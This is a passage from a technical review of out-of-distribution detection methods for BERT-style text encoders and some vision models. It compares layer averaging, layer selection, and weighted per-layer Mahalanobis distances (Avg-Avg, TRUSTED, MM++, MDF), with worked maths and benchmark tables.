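GNOME's average FPR95 was 36.88% on background shifts and about 36.1% on semantic shifts, slightly worse than the better encoder for each kind of shift but far better than the worse one. Some loss is unavoidable because the score combines both encoders. If the two standardised distances were independent and normal for familiar text, a text with an average distance in one encoder would have to lie 2.33 standard deviations out in the other to cross the 95% threshold, compared with 1.64 for that encoder alone. GNOME also did much worse than its average on some individual shifts. With Wikipedia comments as familiar text and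 tweets as unfamiliar, it accepted 85.88% of the tweets.

When the two distances were added without standardising them first, FPR95 rose to 44.00% on background shifts and fell to 33.32% on semantic ones, which suggests that the fine-tuned distance dominated the sum. Concatenating or averaging the two models' vectors before scoring was more than 20 points worse on semantic shifts. Replacing the pretrained CLS vector with the pooled ones hardly changed GNOME's overall average (36.50% against about 35.9%), because the fine-tuned distance already covers most of what pooling adds.

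### Training the intermediate layers for detection

Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, change the training so that every layer contributes to the final vector. Their method, LaCL (layer-agnostic contrastive learning), starts from BERT-base and drops the classification layer. At each of the 12 layers it takes the mean of the token vectors, and a small two-layer network compresses the 768 numbers to 64. The text vector joins the 12 compressed pieces:

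$$z = [\,c_1;\, c_2;\, \dots;\, c_{12}\,].$$

The training uses a supervised contrastive loss, which treats texts of the same class as matching. Since $z$ contains a piece from every layer, this loss acts on every layer directly. Another loss term discourages neighbouring layers from duplicating each other. For coordinate $d$ of the compressed vectors, it computes over the texts $b$ in a batch

$$r_\ell^d = \frac{\sum_b c_{\ell,b}[d]\; c_{\ell+1,b}[d]}{\sqrt{\sum_b c_{\ell,b}[d]^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b c_{\ell+1,b}[d]^2}}$$

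and penalises $r_\ell^d$ wherever it is at least 0.5. The detector then applies the nearest-neighbour cosine score to $z$, once per text.

Cho and colleagues tested LaCL on short assistant queries. The table compares it with the same score on the last-layer mean of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Banking77 is a set of customer queries to a bank. In the first two rows, half of the intents are unfamiliar.

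| Familiar and unfamiliar text | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LaCL | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, LaCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, split by intent | 0.921 | 0.949 | 39.0% | 26.6% |
| Banking77, split by intent | 0.886 | 0.929 | 55.6% | 35.7% |
| CLINC150 and its out-of-scope queries | 0.975 | 0.983 | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| CLINC150 and Banking77 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| CLINC150 and SNIPS | 0.961 | 0.982 | 27.1% | 8.1% |

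Most of the gain came from the contrastive loss rather than from using many layers. In a step-by-step comparison on Banking77, this loss alone lowered FPR95 from 55.4% to 39.6%. Connecting all layers lowered it further to 37.6%, and penalizing duplicate layers lowered it to 35.1%. The lower layers still helped somewhat, since leaving out the bottom six at detection time raised FPR95 to 37.3%.

The experiments do not include a background shift with unchanged classes, so they do not show whether LaCL preserves information about length and style. It may not, as argued for the classification loss, because it applies a loss based on class labels to every layer. A result from Uppaal and colleagues hints at this. With IMDB as familiar text and SST-2 as unfamiliar, adding a supervised contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.893 to 0.865.

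For the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa-base, these are the choices that helped:

| Encoder | Kind of shift | Choice that helped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | Background | Last-layer CLS vector | FPR95 29.9%, against 36.0% for the mean over the first and last layers |
| Without fine-tuning | Semantic | Mean of tokens over the first and last layers | FPR95 47.5%, against 70.7% for the last-layer CLS vector |
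| Fine-tuned classifier | Background | Mean of tokens over all layers | AUROC 0.976 against 0.699 (IMDB), 0.823 against 0.755 (Customer Reviews) |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Semantic | Little difference | AUROC gains of 0.003 and 0.004 from all tokens and layers |

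## Selecting layers and averaging their vectors before scoring

The simplest form of feature averaging is a plain average over all layers. Other methods average only some of the layers, weight them unequally, or join their vectors end to end.

### Averaging every token in every layer

Chen and colleagues call their method Avg-Avg because it averages twice. It takes the mean-pooled vector $z_\ell$ of each layer, and then the mean of these vectors over a set of layers $M$:

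$$z = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} z_\ell .$$

Avg-Avg uses every layer, so $M=\{1,\dots,L\}$, but leaves out the token vectors $h_0^j$ from before layer 1. The averaged vector has the same dimension as a single layer's vector, so the detector is no harder to fit than one on the last layer. The reference texts go through the same two averages, and the score is the Mahalanobis distance. The classifier needs no retraining.

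The table shows FAR95 in percent for RoBERTa-base, from the same experiments as the earlier comparison of the last-layer CLS vector with the mean.

| Familiar text | CLS, last layer | CLS, all layers | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 48.82 | 34.73 | 10.67 |
| IMDB | 2.86 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| TREC-10 | 2.25 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 15.75 | 15.67 | 1.35 |
| Average | 17.42 | 13.26 | 3.12 |

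Averaging the CLS vector over layers lowered the average error by 4.2 points, and averaging the tokens of the last layer lowered it by 2.6. Doing both (Avg-Avg) lowered it by 14.3, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the ordinary tokens of earlier layers, as in the probing tests. Avg-Avg also beat the best earlier method in the comparison, a contrastive training loss by Zhou and colleagues that reached 12.45% but requires retraining the classifier.

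The benchmark probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, because Chen and colleagues compared averaging rules on a single pair of datasets, SST-2 and newsgroup posts, that is also part of the main benchmark. AUROC on this pair was 0.905 for the last-layer CLS vector, 0.987 for the token mean over the first and last layers, and 0.9999 for Avg-Avg. The posts are far longer than the SST-2 sentences, so part of this result may reflect text length, as with the IMDB reviews.

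The method helped all five encoders Chen and colleagues tried, but by very different amounts. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four familiar datasets, and the change on the datasets with the largest and smallest gains.

| Encoder | CLS, last layer | Avg-Avg | Change on SST-2 | Change on TREC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 0.937 | 0.983 | +0.096 | +0.010 |
| DistilRoBERTa-base | 0.958 | 0.992 | +0.072 | +0.009 |
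| BERT-base | 0.975 | 0.985 | +0.022 | −0.005 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.967 | 0.993 | +0.059 | +0.005 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.968 | 0.992 | +0.051 | +0.002 |

With Avg-Avg, all five encoders score within 0.01 of one another, so each encoder's gain depends mostly on how poorly its last-layer CLS vector performed. BERT's CLS vector performed best, and BERT gained least from Avg-Avg, which slightly lowered its score on TREC-10.

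Averaging also mattered more than the encoder's pretraining. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three RoBERTa versions that other researchers had trained as general sentence encoders. With their default pooling, average FAR95 was between 13.4% and 17.3%. With Avg-Avg it was between 2.2% and 3.3%, close to ordinary RoBERTa's 3.1%.

### What averaging does to each layer's contribution

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Avg-Avg lacks a strict theoretical justification. Part of its effect follows from how transformers build their hidden states. In a pre-norm transformer, the usual design for recent language models, layer $k$ computes an update $u_k$ from a normalised copy of its input and adds the update to the input itself. The hidden state of any token is then a running sum:

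$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+u_\ell = h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}u_k .$$

The last layer contains each update exactly once. In an average over layers 1 to $L$, update $k$ appears in layer $k$ and every later layer, which makes $L-k+1$ layers out of $L$:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h_\ell = h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{L-k+1}{L}\,u_k .$$

With 12 layers, the first update has a weight of 1, the seventh a weight of 1/2, and the last a weight of 1/12. The starting vector $h_0$ keeps its full weight even though Avg-Avg leaves out layer 0. The mean over tokens is also a weighted sum, so the same weights apply to mean-pooled vectors.

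For any set of layers, the weight of update $k$ is the share of selected layers at depth $k$ or deeper. Averaging only the first and last layers gives the first update a weight of 1 and every other update a weight of 1/2. A plain average never gives a later update more weight than an earlier one.

These weights affect the Mahalanobis distance only when updates share directions. If each update had its own directions, the inverse covariance would cancel the rescaling. Suppose that, along one direction, the first update has a variance of 0.25 in familiar text, and unfamiliar texts are shifted by 1. The last update adds independent variation with a variance of 4 along the same direction. In the last layer, the shift adds only $1/(0.25+4)\approx 0.24$ to the squared distance. In the average, the last update's weight of 1/12 reduces its variance to $4/144\approx 0.03$, so the shift adds about 3.6.

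It is just as possible that the shift occurs only in the last update and the large variation comes from the first. The shift then adds 0.24 to the squared distance in the last layer and less than 0.002 in the average. Averaging should therefore help when fine-tuning has obscured background information with class information, and can hurt when only the top layers distinguish the unfamiliar text. The large gains on background shifts are consistent with averaging helping in this way. On semantic shifts, averaging brought almost no gain but no loss.

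BERT and RoBERTa use post-norm layers, which normalise the sum after adding the update, so the formula above is not exact for the encoders in these experiments. Each normalisation also rescales the contributions of earlier layers. As a rough model, suppose every layer multiplies the sum by the same factor $c$. Update $k$ then reaches layer $\ell$ with weight $c^{\ell-k+1}$. For $c=0.9$ and 12 layers, the first update has a weight of 0.28 in the last layer, and the last update has a weight of 0.90. In the average over layers, their weights are 0.54 and 0.075. Averaging still favours early updates, and here it also partly offsets the shrinkage from repeated rescaling. The true factor varies with the text and the layer, so these numbers are only illustrative.

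Layers with long vectors can dominate a plain average. If the vectors of three layers have lengths 10, 20 and 90, the longest makes up three quarters of the total length, and the average is close to a rescaled copy of that layer. In a pre-norm model, where nothing shrinks the running sum, this is a real risk. One remedy is to scale each layer's vector to length 1 before averaging:

$$\tilde z_\ell = \frac{z_\ell}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert} .$$

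Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested this scaling on single-layer vectors of image models. Vector length varied strongly within and between classes and correlated with the Mahalanobis distance. Scaling to unit length consistently improved detection, but it also discards any information the length carries, so the result may not hold for text.

### TRUSTED: averaged layers with a depth score

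Colombo and colleagues also average all layers with equal weights, but replace the Mahalanobis distance with IRW depth. Their detector, TRUSTED, measures the depth of a text's averaged vector among the averaged vectors of the training texts in the predicted class.

They considered another way of merging layers, Wasserstein barycentres, but chose the ordinary mean for its simplicity and low cost.

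The formula for IRW depth is a better guide for implementation than the paper's pseudocode, which averages a text's rank over random directions without first taking the smaller of the shares of reference texts on either side. A text's rank along a direction $u$ and its rank along $-u$ add up to the number of reference texts, so a plain average of ranks is near half that number for every text and can't distinguish unfamiliar texts from familiar ones.

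Colombo and colleagues tested over 51,000 configurations because they objected to earlier papers that drew conclusions from a single trained model. The main comparison averages results from 1,440 of them, covering three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), four familiar datasets, eight unfamiliar ones, three random seeds and five checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The table shows the mean and spread of AUROC across configurations.

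| Text vector | Mahalanobis distance | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.938 ± 0.098 | 0.926 ± 0.080 |
| All layers joined end to end | 0.904 ± 0.115 | 0.961 ± 0.049 |
| Mean of all layers | 0.812 ± 0.153 | 0.970 ± 0.040 (TRUSTED) |

TRUSTED improves on the last-layer Mahalanobis distance by 0.032, and its results have less than half the spread. The spread includes differences between datasets and encoders, so it measures how consistent a method is across settings rather than the uncertainty in its average.

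The gain depended on which dataset served as familiar text. AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.938 with SST-2, from 0.933 to 0.986 with IMDB and from 0.976 to 0.984 with newsgroup posts, but fell from 0.990 to 0.976 with TREC-10. FPR95, which in this paper treats unfamiliar text as the positive class, rose from 4.4% to 12.2% with TREC-10. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse for almost every method and encoder. On RoBERTa, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps.

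The table also contradicts the Avg-Avg results. Chen and colleagues found that averaging layers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.993. Colombo and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.812. Both groups used fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers and the same four familiar datasets. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged vectors do not follow the normal distribution that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the distance worked very well on the averaged vectors of Chen and colleagues.

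The two groups may also have computed the distance differently. Colombo and colleagues define it using only the predicted class, even for the covariance matrix. Their newsgroup data has about 750 training texts per class, fewer than the 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix of an average class can't be inverted without some correction. But last-layer vectors have the same problem, and the distance worked well on them, so the disagreement remains unexplained. Comparing the scores of held-out familiar texts with those of the texts used for fitting is an easy safeguard, because a large gap means that the covariance estimate is poor.

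### How much better layer selection could help

Colombo et al. and Chen et al. both use all layers. Chen et al. also measured how much a better choice of layers could improve detection. Using RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, they searched for the best set of layers of each size, judging the sets on the unfamiliar test data. The best AUROC rose with the number of layers and levelled off after four. It peaked at seven layers, only 0.3 percentage points above Avg-Avg.

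There are 792 ways to choose seven layers out of 12, so chance probably inflates even this small advantage. However, the search covered only one familiar dataset and unfamiliar texts from other corpora. It did not include semantic shifts, where selection could help more.

Several recent methods from image research select or weight layers using only familiar data. The experiments described below all use images, so they show whether the idea can work but not whether it works on text.

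### Choosing layers by the entropy of familiar scores

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To score an image, the detector compares the image's vector with the vectors of short descriptions of the known classes, such as "a photo of a [class name]", and turns the similarities into probabilities. The score $S(x)$ is the highest probability, and here a high score means a familiar image. The same calculation works at every layer because the model's final projection can also be applied to intermediate vectors.

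The selection procedure needs only unlabelled familiar images:

1. Compute the score $S_\ell(x)$ of each familiar image at each layer $\ell$.
2. List candidate sets of at most five layers that all include the last layer. For a 12-layer model there are 562.
3. For each candidate set $C$, average the scores of its layers for every image, $\bar S_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell\in C}S_\ell(x)$.
4. Sort these averages into a histogram with $B$ bins, where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, and compute the entropy $H(C)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$.
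5. Keep the set with the lowest entropy, and use its average score to test new images.

Entropy is low when most familiar images have similar scores. With four bins, shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.80, while four equal shares give 1.39. The reasoning is that unfamiliar scores are easier to distinguish when familiar ones are close together.

Low entropy is only a proxy for good detection, because it does not depend on unfamiliar data. A set of layers that gave every image almost the same score could have low entropy and still be useless. If the histogram spans the lowest to the highest score, a single extreme image can also push the others into a few bins, which lowers the entropy without improving detection.

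Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested single layers across seven families of vision models and found that the last layer was usually the best. Using a single intermediate layer instead brought at best small and inconsistent gains. Combining layers helped more, and combinations of three to six worked best. For one CLIP model (ViT-B/16), with ImageNet photographs as familiar data and familiar images as the positive class, the selected combination lowered average FPR95 across four unfamiliar sets from 42.27% to 30.70%, although it raised FPR95 on one of them from 37.41% to 45.58%. For a larger CLIP model, the average barely changed, from 37.16% to 37.09%, and vision transformers trained on class labels also gained little from combining layers.

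An ablation suggests that the entropy rule contributes less than combining layers does. The rule gave better results than six other selection strategies. Random sets of layers did about as well on average, but their results varied much more, so the rule mainly helps by avoiding a bad set. The best sets were similar within one familiar dataset but differed between datasets, so a set chosen for one application cannot simply be reused in another.

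The number of histogram bins can matter a great deal with little data. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, applied the rule to brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 familiar images. Changing the number of bins moved AUROC by up to 19 points. Their remedy is to compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and select the set with the lowest average:

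$$\bar H(C)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\in\{4,8,16,32,64\}}H_B(C).$$

The results are good on brain scans but mixed on tissue images. With one medical version of CLIP and a mild change in the brain scans, AUROC was 0.904 for the last layer, 0.500 for the rule with 16 bins and 0.973 for the averaged rule. On tissue images, the same model's AUROC was 0.527 for the last layer and 0.364 for the averaged rule, which is much worse than guessing. Averaging over bin counts makes the choice more stable, but the set of layers with the lowest entropy can still perform poorly.

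Both papers average per-layer scores instead of vectors, and both use the highest class probability, so the rule would need adapting for a text detector that averages vectors. One could average the vectors from each candidate set of layers, compute Mahalanobis distances for held-out familiar texts, and compare the entropies of those distances across the sets. The class-free distance always averages to the number of dimensions over the texts used for fitting, whichever layers are chosen. The entropy would therefore mainly measure how widely the distances spread around that average, and one would need to test whether a narrow spread goes with good detection.

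### Choosing layers by compression and joining them end to end

Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, select layers by looking for sudden compression, meaning points in the network where the vectors suddenly start to vary in fewer directions. They scale each layer's vectors to length 1 and estimate the covariance of the familiar vectors around their class means. They then divide the eigenvalues of that matrix, which measure the variance along each of its principal directions, by their sum to get shares $\bar\lambda_i$. The entropy of the shares, divided by the layer's number of dimensions $D_\ell$, is its entropy density:

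$$\rho_\ell=-\frac{1}{D_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{D_\ell}\bar\lambda_i\log\bar\lambda_i,\qquad \Delta_\ell=\rho_{\ell-1}-\rho_\ell .$$

The drop $\Delta_\ell$ is large when a layer concentrates the variation in fewer directions than the layer before it. In four dimensions, equal shares of the variation give a density of 0.35, and shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.15. If a layer with equal shares were followed by one with these unequal shares, the drop at the later layer would be 0.20. MM++ always keeps the last hidden layer and adds the $K-1$ other layers with the largest positive drops. The main experiments use $K=2$, so they add only one intermediate layer.

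Instead of averaging the selected layers, MM++ joins their scaled vectors end to end:

$$\phi(x)=[\,\tilde z_{\ell_1};\dots;\tilde z_{\ell_K}\,].$$

It then computes the per-class Mahalanobis distance of $\phi(x)$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ now also includes the covariances between layers. Suppose each of two layers contributes one number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 in familiar inputs. An input with the values 1.5 and −1.5 is ordinary in each layer, and the sum of the two squared distances, 4.5, is not unusual either. Averaging the two numbers gives 0, exactly the familiar mean, which hides the inconsistency between the layers. The squared distance of the joined vector is 45, because familiar inputs almost never have values this large with opposite signs in the two layers.

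Joining $K$ layers makes the covariance matrix larger, with $K \times D$ rows for a transformer of width $D$. Hossain and colleagues therefore shrink the estimate towards a multiple of the identity matrix, by an amount calculated from the familiar data. Shrinkage accounts for most of the improvement in one of their tests, which used corrupted photographs as unfamiliar data. AUROC was 0.749 for the last layer alone with unit-length scaling, 0.761 for two joined layers without shrinkage and 0.844 with it. In a separate sweep, results rose clearly from $K=1$ to $K=2$, fell at $K=3$ and then rose again. The intermediate layer seems to help, but the uneven curve suggests that the size of the drop is an imperfect guide to which layers to add.

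With ImageNet as the familiar data, MM++ averaged an AUROC of 0.922 over five unfamiliar sets, and the scaled last layer averaged 0.898. With a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few images, MM++ averaged 0.839 over six unfamiliar sets, and the scaled last layer averaged 0.802.

The selection rule could run unchanged on a fine-tuned text classifier, since it needs only hidden states and class labels. The closest evidence on text comes from Colombo and colleagues, who concatenated all the layers of their encoders. This lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.938 to 0.904 and raised that of the IRW depth from 0.926 to 0.961. Concatenating BERT's 12 layers gives 9,216 numbers per text, but TREC-10 has only 4,907 training texts, so the covariance matrix cannot be estimated reliably there without strong shrinkage. Estimating it for two concatenated layers with shrinkage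 is much easier, so the Mahalanobis distance's poor result on 12 layers is little evidence of how it would do on two.

### Unequal weights for the layers

A third alternative keeps all layers but weights them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, mix the layers of a pretrained transformer with calculated importance weights, and then measure a single Mahalanobis distance in the blended space. In general form,

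$$z=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell z_\ell,\qquad \alpha_\ell\ge 0,\quad \sum_\ell\alpha_\ell=1 .$$

Avg-Avg sets every weight to $1/L$, and a last-layer detector sets $\alpha_L=1$. In a pre-norm model, update $k$ has weight $\sum_{\ell\ge k}\alpha_\ell$ in the mixture. If the last of 12 layers has a weight of 1/2 and the others share the rest equally, the last update has weight 0.5, compared with 0.083 in a plain average, while the first still has weight 1. Adjusting the weights allows a compromise between a last layer that separates classes well and earlier layers that keep background information.

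Hossain and colleagues describe the weights as based on variance. They also describe X-Mahalanobis as summing separate per-layer distances, but according to the original abstract, it mixes the layers' vectors before computing the distance. This affects their argument against the method, because mixing vectors and summing scores lose different information.

X-Mahalanobis did better than MM++ on the standard ImageNet benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.943 against 0.922. On the version with unequal class sizes, it was slightly worse on AUROC (0.835 against 0.839) and slightly better on FPR95 (47.95% against 50.20%). X-Mahalanobis also fine-tuned the classifier on the familiar data and MM++ did not, so these comparisons do not show how much the layer weights contributed.

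## Weighted sums of per-layer distances

Mixing the layers' vectors before scoring can cancel a deviation that points one way in one layer and the opposite way in another. Score aggregation, which scores every layer first, avoids this. Its simplest form is a weighted sum,

$$S(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, s_\ell(x),$$

where $s_\ell(x)$ is the score of text $x$ at layer $\ell$ and $w_\ell$ is the layer's weight. Setting every weight to 1 looks neutral, but it favours the layers whose scores vary most.

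### Putting the layers on one scale

Suppose layer A gives familiar texts an average score of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and layer B gives them an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A new text scores 110 in layer A and 16 in layer B. Its layer A score is ordinary, only half a standard deviation above average, but its layer B score is six standard deviations above.

The raw sum is 126, compared with an average of 110 for familiar text. If the layers are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2+1^2}\approx 20$, so the new text is only 0.8 standard deviations above that average, and ordinary variation in layer A hides the anomaly.

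The remedy is to standardise each layer's score as GNOME does, $t_\ell(x)=(s_\ell(x)-m_\ell)/\sigma_\ell$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over held-out familiar texts. The new text then scores 0.5 and 6, for a sum of 6.5. The sum of two independent standardised scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the text is about 4.6 standard deviations above normal. That is much better than 0.8 but below the 6 that layer B gives alone. The same kind of loss occurs when GNOME combines two encoders.

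### Why correlated layers add little

Neighbouring layers of a transformer hold similar vectors, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of standardised scores has correlation $r$, the average of $L$ scores has variance

$$V=\frac{1+(L-1)r}{L}.$$

With 12 layers and $r=0.9$, the variance of the average is 0.91, only slightly below the variance of 1 for a single layer. The table shows how much averaging 12 layers helps if unfamiliar texts score one standard deviation higher than familiar ones in every layer, and the scores are normal with the same correlations in both groups.

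| Correlation between layers | Variance of the average | Shift in standard deviations of the average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 1 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.36 | 0.832 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 3.46 | 0.993 |

Any large gain must therefore come from differences between layers, either because their scores for familiar text vary separately or because different unfamiliar texts stand out in different layers. But averaging can also hide a text that stands out in only one layer. If a text stands out by six standard deviations in one of twelve layers and not at all in the others, the average rises by only 0.5. At $r=0.9$ that is about half a standard deviation of the average, which is too small to detect at any sensible threshold.

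A designer can measure the correlations between layers' distances on held-out familiar texts before building anything. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports correlations for a different per-layer statistic, the size of the gradient with respect to each layer's parameters. The correlation was strong between adjacent layers but fell quickly as layers got further apart. If distances in text encoders behave the same way, a few widely spaced layers would give most of the benefit of all twelve.

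### Learning the weights from outliers

Lee and colleagues, who introduced the per-class Mahalanobis score for images, also introduced the weighted sum of its per-layer versions. They learned the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability that an input is unfamiliar as

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell w_\ell s_\ell(x)\big)}$$

and fits $b$ and the weights to labelled examples of both kinds. A layer that does not help to separate them gets a weight near zero. With a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and house-number images (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data, the sum raised AUROC from 0.939 for the last layer to 0.984. The share of unfamiliar images detected, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, rose from 54.5% to 91.5%.

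Logistic regression needs outliers as well as familiar examples, because a fit on familiar examples alone would label everything familiar. Lee and colleagues drew the outliers for fitting and testing from the same dataset. The weights therefore reflect which layers detect those outliers, and they have the same weakness as an oracle layer.

Outliers may not be available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments with adversarial images instead. These are familiar images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images detected for some of their 18 combinations of network and datasets, and the average over all 18.

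| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Tuned on real outliers | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| Average of all 18 | | 94.7 | 86.1 |

Some combinations lost almost no detections, while others lost a third or more. The layer weights may not explain the whole loss, since Lee and colleagues also tuned a small change to the input images on the same data. The substitute is also hard to apply to text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can.

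### An ellipsoid around all layers

Xu and colleagues derived weights from familiar text alone. Their method, Mahalanobis distance as features (MDF), starts from the idea that familiar data can be described, without labels, by the smallest ellipsoid that contains most of it.

Join the vectors of all layers end to end, $\Phi(x)=[z_1;\dots;z_L]$, and let the ellipsoid have centre $c$, shape matrix $\Sigma$ and radius $R$. The problem is

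$$\min_{R,c,\Sigma,\xi}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad (\Phi(x_i)-c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Phi(x_i)-c)\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0 .$$

The slack $\xi_i$ allows text $i$ to lie outside the ellipsoid with a penalty, whose size is set by a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1. For a 12-layer encoder with 768 numbers per vector, $\Phi(x)$ has 9,216 entries and $\Sigma$ has about 85 million, too many to optimise. Xu and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

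1. They assume that $\Sigma$ is block-diagonal, with one block $\Sigma_\ell$ per layer and zeros elsewhere. The distance then splits into a sum over layers, $\sum_\ell (z_\ell-c_\ell)^\top\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(z_\ell-c_\ell)$.
2. They replace each centre $c_\ell$ by the mean of the familiar vectors, and each block by the covariance matrix of the familiar vectors divided by an unknown number, $\Sigma_\ell=\hat\Sigma_\ell/w_\ell$. The distance becomes $\sum_\ell w_\ell M_\ell(x)$, where $M_\ell(x)$ is the class-free Mahalanobis distance at layer $\ell$.
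3. They treat the 12 distances as a text's features, $M(x)=[M_1(x),\dots,M_{12}(x)]$, and fit the weights with a linear one-class support vector machine (SVM).

The block-diagonal assumption ignores covariances between layers, so a text can go undetected if its features are ordinary at each layer but inconsistent across layers, as in the two-layer example used for MM++.

The last step needs care, because the simplified problem in the paper has a trivial solution. It minimises $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+R^2$ plus the slack while keeping $\langle w,M(x_i)\rangle\le R^2+\xi_i$, and setting every variable to zero satisfies all the constraints at no cost. AP-OOD needs its log-norm term to prevent the same kind of collapse. The standard linear one-class SVM avoids it by rewarding an offset $\rho$ from zero:

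$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,M(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0 .$$

Its solution is a weighted average of the familiar texts' feature vectors, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i M(x_i)$, where the $\alpha_i$ are non-negative, sum to 1 and cannot exceed $1/(\nu N)$. At $\nu=1$, $w$ is the plain average of these vectors. All 12 layer weights are then equal, because class-free distances average about 768 in every layer over the fitting texts. With smaller $\nu$, the weights depend on the familiar texts with the smallest weighted sums, so they can differ between layers.

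If the distances enter the SVM unscaled, the weights depend only on the sizes of the familiar texts' distances, so they contain no information about which layers detect unfamiliar text well. In this case, standard software also labels texts with small weighted sums as outliers, but texts far from the familiar ones have large sums. The implementation must therefore use $\langle w,M(x)\rangle$ itself as the anomaly score.

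### MDF on film reviews and assistant queries

Xu and colleagues tested MDF, which takes the mean of the token vectors at each layer, on the same SST and CLINC150 tasks as their layer-by-layer curves. The table shows AUROC. The single-layer baseline uses the oracle choice of layer and pooling. "Euclidean features" replaces the Mahalanobis distances with 12 Euclidean distances, one per layer. The last three rows add fine-tuning without class labels.

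| Detector | BERT, SST | BERT, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, SST | RoBERTa, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.927 | 0.646 | 0.898 | 0.599 |
| Mean over layers | 0.818 | 0.629 | 0.910 | 0.571 |
| Maximum over layers | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.932 | 0.549 |
| Euclidean features | 0.901 | 0.553 | 0.995 | 0.569 |
| MDF | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.998 | 0.786 |
| MDF, masked-word training | 0.936 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.801 |
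| MDF, training against public text | 0.970 | 0.812 | 0.992 | 0.805 |
| MDF, both | 0.981 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.844 |

Without fine-tuning, MDF has the highest AUROC in every column. Its lead over the best single layer is only 0.006 with BERT on SST, but on CLINC150 it is 0.121 with BERT and 0.187 with RoBERTa. Out-of-scope queries are only 18% of the CLINC150 test set, so precision matters as well. The area under the precision-recall curve for these queries is 0.227 with RoBERTa's best layer and 0.426 with MDF, compared with about 0.18 for random guessing.

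MDF combines distances from several layers and rescales each layer with its covariance matrix, while the single-layer and pooled baselines feed raw vectors to a one-class SVM. The Euclidean features, which combine distances without the rescaling, partly separate the two effects. For RoBERTa on SST, combining 12 plain distances was enough to reach 0.995. On CLINC150, the Euclidean features did worse than a single layer, so the gain there depends on the covariance matrices. A Mahalanobis distance at one well-chosen layer might have achieved much of that gain, but the baselines do not include one. The weak results for the mean over layers do not contradict Avg-Avg, since Chen and colleagues scored their averaged vectors with the Mahalanobis distance and used fine-tuned classifiers.

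MDF corrected one of the single-layer detector's errors by ranking the out-of-scope query about solving algebraic equations in the most unusual quarter of test texts. But like the single-layer and word-frequency detectors, it still ranked "what oil is best for chicken" in the most familiar quarter. Xu and colleagues suspect that this query resembles the familiar requests for recipes.

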